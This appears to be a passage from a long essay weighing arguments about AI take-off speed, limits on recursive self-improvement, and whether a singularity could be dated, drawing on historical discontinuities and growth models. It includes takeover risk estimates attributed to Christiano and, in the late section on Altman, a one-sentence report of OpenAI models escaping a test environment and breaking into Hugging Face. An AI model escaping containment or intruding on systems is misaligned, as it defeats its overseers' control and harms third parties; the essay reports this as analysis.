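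The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which is a hundred years' progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

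They found 88 jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from just ten events, because one event can affect several trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
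| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
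| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Jumps were most common in product features that are good to have but are not the product's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for the 16 trends of this kind and 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Even nuclear weapons, Christiano's main exception, did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

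All this supports Christiano to some extent. He expects usefulness to rise smoothly because developers work directly on it, and the study found fewer jumps in measures that came closer to a technology's purpose. But the study also contains good examples of Yudkowsky's thresholds. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly the 1,600 or so miles. By 1919 their range was long enough, and the record reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

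Such a threshold can make a jump predictable. Grace points out that a missile with no power for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Someone tracking rocket speeds could therefore have forecast the 1957 jump. AI might produce a similar jump if, for example, its research skills improved steadily but were of little use until it could complete a whole project without help.

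Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. But two trends are a small sample, and they don't include Go, the game in which Yudkowsky saw a break.

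A jump can also disappear if we assume a different curve for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. After it was built, shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build anything larger. Historians of AI could have the same trouble deciding whether a jump happened if they disagreed about the trend before it.

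Of the trends, 32 percent contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose most of them because someone already suspected a jump, so its researchers treat the figure as at best an upper bound on the chance of such a jump in AI. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those were large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and the post suggests that even this may be too high.

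Both percentages cover long stretches of history, but the question about AI concerns the next few years. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about 1 percent per decade, but they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. If AI makes centuries' worth of progress in a decade, the share of progress is probably the better guide, although the choice of cases inflates that too. The study's hundred-year threshold also suits ships better than AI. AI changes so fast that a jump of two years could matter a great deal, and the study would not have counted it.

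Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing, although the data show no clear jump. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress.

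### A smooth path to a crisis

Continuous change can still be very fast. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures take-off from when AI could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Its model is continuous, but it gives about a 50 percent chance that this would take less than three years and a 25 percent chance that it would take less than one, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. Take-off would be this fast partly because AI would probably automate much of AI research before the rest of the economy.

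Altman ends his essay by hoping that we "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". The blogger Zvi replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that by default things will clearly not be fine. A smooth path does give people more warning. Christiano wrote in 2018 that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would lead to much. He noted that Covid had come in fairly predictable waves, and rich countries still didn't hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves.

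By November 2026 Christiano himself expected a crisis soon. He had helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, and he had just joined OpenAI's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at lectures in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

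In an interview a few days later, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He thought people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that thieves might steal any system that a laboratory held back for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes his advice to laboratories working on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now".

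None of this requires a discontinuity, but it may fail the test for a slow take-off that Christiano proposed in 2018, which is that world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. World output is growing at around 3 percent a year, far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled within the following year, the take-off would count as fast by his definition, even if the AI systems' abilities had all improved smoothly. His forecast of a slow take-off could still come true if factories, laws and habits held back the economic effects for several years, though on his own estimates an AI takeover might already have happened by then.

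## The case that self-improvement will not run away

A fast take-off, continuous or not, needs a self-improvement loop strong enough to keep speeding itself up. Sceptics accept that the loop exists but doubt that it is that strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from writing all their own code in 2021 to using agents that write entire files. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. Sceptics claim that such help can speed up research without making it keep accelerating.

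### Why growth might slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest version of the case in his 2024 journal article *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

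Thorstad asks for unusually strong evidence that self-improvement will run away, because such an unusual claim starts out improbable. That seems fair if the claim is that growth will accelerate through many thousandfold increases. The claim that AI research will go ten times faster for a few years needs much less evidence.

His next reason is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. AI researchers would face the same problem, however clever they were. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that most AI systems up to then had improved quickly at first and much more slowly later, so self-improvement might slow down too.

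But progress can continue for a long time even as ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The doubling continued anyway, and the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. In a self-improvement loop, each gain also adds to the research effort. The outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty, which the fishing pond analogy doesn't show.

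Physical limits are a good argument against infinite growth but a poor one against a very large rise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a mathematical singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding in a finite time, which can't happen if every round takes at least a second. Thorstad expects limits to matter much earlier, because chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. That might soon slow hardware progress. But *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) says that computation as a whole is far from any limit set by the available matter, even while listing arguments against self-improving software.

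Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether those gains are small depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. For self-improvement, the useful scale would be how much AI research a system can do, which none of the five tasks measures.

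### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It also confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much less able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Walsh made the related objection that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, which *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes in its reply to him. These objections work well against the Turing example but are weaker against AI systems that already write most of a laboratory's code, because researchers can now measure those systems' design skill directly.

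In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the growth rate of intelligence as "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Once the system does the work itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is cI for some constant c, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is cI², which is hyperbolic growth. Bostrom justified the second case by supposing that a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, broadly in line with the history of hardware and software.

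Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant, because chip research rose eighteenfold, and that capacity isn't intelligence. The first objection matters less than it seems to, because transistor counts rose more than a millionfold over the same period. The effort per additional transistor therefore still fell steeply, though less steeply than Bostrom assumed. If design ability had risen in proportion to transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's second objection is stronger, because Bostrom's historical argument depends on something like the claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would make.

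Bostrom also listed ways progress might become easy, such as more hardware, training on the whole Library of Congress, or one clever insight about software. Thorstad agrees that hardware and data would help, but sees no reason they should help for long enough. A clever insight is also possible, but Bostrom gave no evidence that anyone is close to one.

### The slowest part of the work

Thorstad's remaining reason is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the whole project is only ten times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

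| Share of the work AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share is 10 times faster | If that share is 100 times faster | If that share is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

This makes the largest speed-ups in *AI 2027* look hard to reach. Research can go 250 times faster only if the parts that AI can't speed up make up no more than 0.4 percent of the original work, and 2,000 times faster only if they make up no more than 0.05 percent.

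A tenfold speed-up would still be drastic, though not an intelligence explosion. If it lasted a year, AI research would make as much progress as it used to make in ten. An ability that used to double every year would double about every five weeks and grow about a thousandfold by the end of the year.

The ceiling can also rise. If AI takes over half of the last 10 percent of tasks, the ceiling goes from ten to twenty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. By design, the model omits shortages of computing power, which could remain even once AI can do everything a human researcher does.

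*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes three ways computing power could be a bottleneck, because laboratories need it to run experiments, to run the AI researchers and to train new models. If a laboratory spends half its time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments on a fixed stock of chips, infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its pace, unless they also made do with fewer or smaller experiments.

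### Can extra researchers make up for scarce chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can keep raising its research effort by adding labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. When σ is one half, the formula for research effort becomes Amdahl's law.

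In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

F is the research effort that computing power K and labour L produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how the quality already reached affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI that can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows with A.

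If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and growth explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes.

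But AI models were also growing, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

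They don't choose between these answers. The first estimate has somewhat better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The second depends on a rough guess, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Both estimates also come from laboratories staffed by people, so neither is much evidence about a laboratory whose research labour suddenly grows a thousandfold.

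AI might also get around the bottleneck. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but an AI could keep getting better at it.

### Discoveries that need experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

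Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but he thought "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. He expected people to wonder why the singularity had never come, and eventually to realise that it already had.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a more intelligent researcher could run more experiments at once, choose better ones and learn more from each, so that ten might do the work of a thousand. As an example of research speeding up, it cites the Second World War, when it guesses innovation went three or four times faster than before. That estimate is generous, because radar and jet engines were already in development when the war began. The hot-air balloon supports the argument better. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make one but apparently never thought of it, so at least some discoveries are held up only by a lack of ideas.

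The worse researchers are now at choosing which hypotheses to test, the more better choices can speed up their work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents whose intelligence affects which hypothesis they test but not how long the test takes. If an ordinary agent picks the best hypothesis 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, an agent that always picks the best can be at most ten times as fast. That ceiling depends on the assumed 10 percent, and would be a thousand times if the ordinary agent picked well only once in a thousand attempts. Slow tests delay even a perfect agent, which took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one where each test took a hundred times as long.

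AI research is mostly digital, so the charge of thinkism is weaker against self-improvement than against the sudden cures that some people expect from it. A researcher can test a piece of code in seconds and a small model in hours, although a full training run may still take months.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the delay to come after AI leaves the laboratory. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider important but still "normal", and reject the view of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their account, new methods have to become products, people have to start using them, and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam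 engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after they had reorganised factories around the assembly line, which took forty years.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, updated the argument in a talk to AI researchers in July. His group had found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. He also estimated that writing code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous coding would then make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts part of this argument despite expecting superintelligence by 2030, and thinks it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

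Narayanan had earlier told O'Reilly that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns, but in July he was more cautious, saying that his framework would hold "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still doubted that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence. A laboratory might announce a self-improving AI that only tries small changes and keeps the ones that work, a process engineers automated long ago. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be far harder.

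He expected self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can test, such as speed and efficiency, and least with creativity. He thought AI was nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem two months later makes that judgement look too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. The solution fits better with his view that AI will improve most where results can be tested, since mathematicians can check a proof.

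Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect AI itself to stop accelerating. An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, while a hospital might still be waiting for a clinical trial of a model several generations older.

### Who decides what counts as better?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Training needs a signal of success, such as whether a program gives the right answer, to stand in for a person's judgement. This works well for code and mathematics, but much less well for deciding which question to study or when to abandon an approach. AI agents did badly at both decisions when researchers tested them on unpublished research questions this summer. Salvaggio expects a closed loop without varied outside input to behave like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker,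 repeating a sound until it becomes noise.

This is a serious problem for a system that improves itself with no outside help. But laboratories have staff, users and experiments that supply new information. If the "self" is the whole laboratory, human judgement becomes the slow part of the work, and Amdahl's law applies again. The limit would then depend on how much of that judgement AI could learn, and automatic tests may help with more of it than Salvaggio allows. For example, laboratories can measure how well a model predicts text, and models that do this better have usually been more useful for many other tasks.

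### How unlikely is an explosion?

People who are sceptical of an intelligence explosion may still give it a substantial probability. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* in November 2026. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

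Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's 2025 interview with him opened with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Full automation and artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not be quite the same milestone, but his forecast appears to have moved about fifteen years closer. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that people need a workable plan in either case.

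## The case that the transition has no visible date

Kevin Kelly argues that nobody will be able to point to the moment of the singularity, however much machines change the world. He made the case in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on The Technium in 2006 and again in 2026. In a new preface, he calls the singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen, even if the real change is already over.

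The essay makes two separate arguments. The first is that exponential growth seems to shoot upward wherever the graph ends, so people in any period can believe that a singularity is just ahead. If this is right, there is no break for anyone to date, which is claim (c). The second is that people inside a change to a higher level of organisation couldn't see it, which Kelly thinks is comparable to a neuron being unable to see the mind it helps to make up. This supports only claim (a), that people inside the transition do not notice it.

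### Why exponential growth always seems about to take off

Kelly's main example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book. For each major event in the history of life and technology, it plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along either one multiply the time by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line. Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, summarised the pattern in September 2005 by saying that major inventions came several thousand years apart 10,000 years ago and a few decades apart a century ago.

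Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis, but he noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should be arriving about a week apart, so he asked why the singularity was still 40 years away. Kelly went further and argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. He thought people could have made the same mistake when cities first appeared or when radio was new.

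Philip Winston made a similar point with a plain exponential curve, in drawings that Kelly added to the essay. At first the curve seems to go vertical in 30 years. Winston then extends it by ten years and redraws it to fit the same space. The part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve seems to go vertical at its new end.

The algebra is short. Suppose a quantity A grows exponentially at a rate k, and someone draws a chart of it that ends at time T. The height of the curve at an earlier time t, as a share of its final height, is:

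A(t)/A(T) = e^(−k(T − t))

The right-hand side depends only on T − t, the time from t to the end of the chart, so the curve has the same shape whether the chart ends in 1800 or in 2026. It always passes a tenth of its final height about 3.3 doubling times before the end, which means the apparent "knee" moves with the edge of the chart. Kelly is right about this, and it's a good reason not to read a date off the bend in any curve with a constant doubling time.

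Hyperbolic growth is different. If A reaches infinity at time s, then A(t) = C/(s − t) for some constant C, and the share becomes:

A(t)/A(T) = (s − T)/(s − t)

Now the shape depends on how close the end of the chart is to s. The table uses two quantities that start at 1 and first double after ten years. The hyperbolic one would reach infinity in year 20.

| Year in which the chart ends | Exponential growth: level five years earlier, as a share of the final level | Hyperbolic growth: the same share |
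|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 75% |
| 10 | 71% | 67% |
| 15 | 71% | 50% |
| 18 | 71% | 29% |
| 19 | 71% | 17% |

The exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every year. The hyperbolic quantity, A, grows by a larger percentage each year, and an observer can work out when it will become infinite. The easiest way is to plot 1/A, which falls in a straight line. In this example, 1/A falls from 1 in year 0 to 0.5 in year 10, so it will reach zero in year 20.

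The Countdown chart shows hyperbolic growth. Kelly treats it as an example of exponential growth, but that wouldn't give a straight line on those axes. In Drum's figures, the gap between one invention and the next is always roughly a quarter or a third of the time from the earlier invention to the present, and infinitely many gaps of that kind fit into a finite time. The social scientist Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, is surprised that Kurzweil does not seem to have recognised the pattern as hyperbolic. Korotayev calculates that the curve has a mathematical singularity in 2029.

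If this is right, Franklin could have discovered his mistake. Suppose the gap after each event is 30 percent of the time then left until 2029. After an event 10,000 years before 1800, the gap would be about 3,070 years, while a line aimed at 1800 would predict 3,000. Franklin could hardly have noticed the difference. But after an event in 1700, the next would have taken 99 years instead of 30. With good records of the eighteenth century, he could have seen that inventions were coming too slowly for a singularity in 1800.

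Kelly could still be right about Franklin for another reason. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, people notice proportional differences more than absolute ones. Someone who lists the milestones of history may likewise count the laptop and the smartphone separately but treat a thousand centuries of stone tools as one event. The apparent singularity would then fall near the list-maker's own time, whenever that was. In a separate book chapter, Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic pattern but concludes that most of the pattern comes from a real acceleration. Comparing lists from different centuries could test this, because bias would make the apparent singularity later in later lists.

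### What a chart can date

The computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that hyperbolas matter much. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano disagreed in the comments, writing that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01 percent, 0.1 percent and eventually 1 percent.

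Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tests this by plotting one divided by the world population. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. A flatter line fits the centuries before 1700, and the two lines cross at about 1693. Growth became roughly four times as fast around then, which Yakovenko attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution. After 2000, the points stay above the steeper line.

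This record has a break near each end of its hyperbolic stretch. Historians can date each one approximately, but the date depends on what they plot. Total population stayed close to the hyperbola until about 2000, even though its growth rate had peaked in 1963.

Nothing real happens in the year a hyperbola reaches infinity, so that year can't be the date of a transition. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, puts that year at 2037 for population and argues that growth began to leave the curve around 1950, 87 years earlier. The Anthropocene is a proposed epoch in which human activity dominates the Earth's environment. Nielsen considers it the natural result of a very long period of hyperbolic growth, and thinks that its onset "cannot be mathematically determined". Kelly's argument therefore still partly applies to hyperbolas, because the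 curve has a definite end but no particular point where the new epoch starts.

A trend break is easier to date. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains that on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, and a change to a faster exponential rate appears as a bend between two straight lines. Unlike the "knee", this bend stays in place when someone extends the chart. Winston's last drawing also uses a logarithmic axis, but its line is straight only because Winston assumed a constant growth rate. Kelly concludes from that line that every point on the curve is equally a singularity.

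### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil had already told Drum by email that extending a line on a chart like the Countdown is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't continue into the future. The chart shows only that change sped up in the past. For a forecast, he wanted a linear time axis.

Kurzweil answered Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but it is hard to see in from outside. "So discussions of infinity are not relevant," he wrote. He agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a high enough level. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in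 a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network followed the same curve from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million, with much greater consequences.

There is a good reply to the argument that exponential growth looks the same from every end point. It looks the same only if people redraw the chart to fit the latest value, and the quantity itself passes each level just once. If it starts at A₀ and grows at rate k, it reaches level L at time ln(L/A₀)/k. Kurzweil's 2045 seems to be a date of this kind. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it appears to come largely from a forecast of computer hardware and a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. The date doesn't require a bend in the curve, but it is only as reliable as that guess.

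Felten objected in his next post that exponential growth doesn't imply an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich. But such an account takes about 70 years to double, while the Arpanet in Kurzweil's example doubled every year. The network went from a scientific tool to part of everyday life within a small fraction of a lifetime.

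The comparison with an event horizon also shows how claim (a) could be true while claim (b), that later observers cannot agree when the transition happened, is false. According to general relativity, a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, yet physicists could calculate when the traveller crossed it.

### Neurons and the first speakers

Kelly considered the argument about levels his most important. He wrote that a mind is a singularity compared with a neuron, because nothing at the lower level can imagine it. From a neuron's point of view, he argued, the growth of a brain would be a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons. He then retold a friend's story in which someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announces to the others that they are talking. Kelly thinks this could never have happened, because people acquired language too gradually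 to notice. The technology writer Esther Dyson gave him the more familiar example of waking up. Dreamers don't know that they could wake, but afterwards they understand what happened.

Kelly concluded that such a discontinuity "can only be seen in retrospect". That supports claim (a) but counts against claim (b). Similarly, people can't notice in a dream that they are about to wake, but an hour later they can usually say to within a few minutes when they woke.

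The other examples suggest that surviving records matter more for dating a transition than the change of level does. Estimates of when speech began differ by hundreds of thousands of years because it left no direct trace. Archaeologists can place the beginnings of writing in Mesopotamia in the centuries before 3000 BC because early examples survive. Unlike neurons, AI researchers keep records and compare this year with last year, so neurons are a poor guide to what people might notice.

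People may also notice an event at once but not realise how much it matters. In *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*, the media blog Snarkmarket's discussion of Kelly's essay, one writer observed that a computer's victory over people at chess "lost its threshold power" once it had happened. That victory can still be dated to May 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

People already disagree about whether the singularity has begun, and when. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman told a podcast in July 2026, and Elon Musk wrote much the same. Both comments came shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that the technology analyst Brian Jackson disagreed, because the models were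 still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also rejected the claim, using Vinge's definition and arguing that current models can't make themselves smarter. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, suggested that the beginning might look like six days in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

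Altman's own statements don't settle on a date either. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". On 6 December 2026, more than four months after saying the world was in the singularity, he said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve" of it (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He may have meant different things by "singularity" on the two podcasts. If he was right in July, Kelly was wrong to call the change completely imperceptible from within, but historians still couldn't rely on impressions like these to date it.

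### Can the curve be smooth and the change sudden?

Kelly's two arguments conflict. He expects later observers to see a discontinuity, but if every point on the curve is alike, there is none for them to find. When Kelly reposted the essay on Substack, a reader raised a related problem. The reader accepted that no point on an exponential curve is special, but argued that a phase transition changes the rules by which a system's parts work together. Such a change can be sudden even if the underlying quantity changes smoothly.

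Freezing is the standard example. If someone removes heat from water at a steady rate, a chart of the heat removed is a straight line, but a chart of the water's hardness rises sharply. Kelly replied that the reader was right and that he had conflated the two ideas. He added that "we could have a phase transition any day now, long before the 'singularity'". This is a large concession, because a change that could come any day should have at least an approximate date, even if the exponential curve would never show it.

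People would then have to measure the right thing. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether AI's recent acceleration reflects a change in kind or only larger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves can't settle the question. If they are right, a smooth record of test scores would be weak evidence for claim (c). Historians would also need to know how laboratories organised their work, including when people stopped choosing which experiments to run.

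### Shalizi's singularity of 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and said it was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Industry transformed human life and the natural world, removed old limits of distance and time, and joined people to machines. It also produced vast, inhuman systems for processing information, by which Shalizi meant markets and modern bureaucracies.

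If Shalizi is right, people can live for a century after a singularity and still expect it in the future. Kelly, by contrast, thought that those who had reached the new level would at least see what had happened. Shalizi's example also gives claim (b) some support. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up his idea but divides the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. The two writers could therefore agree that there was a singularity, yet DeLong would date its end 92 years later than Shalizi does.

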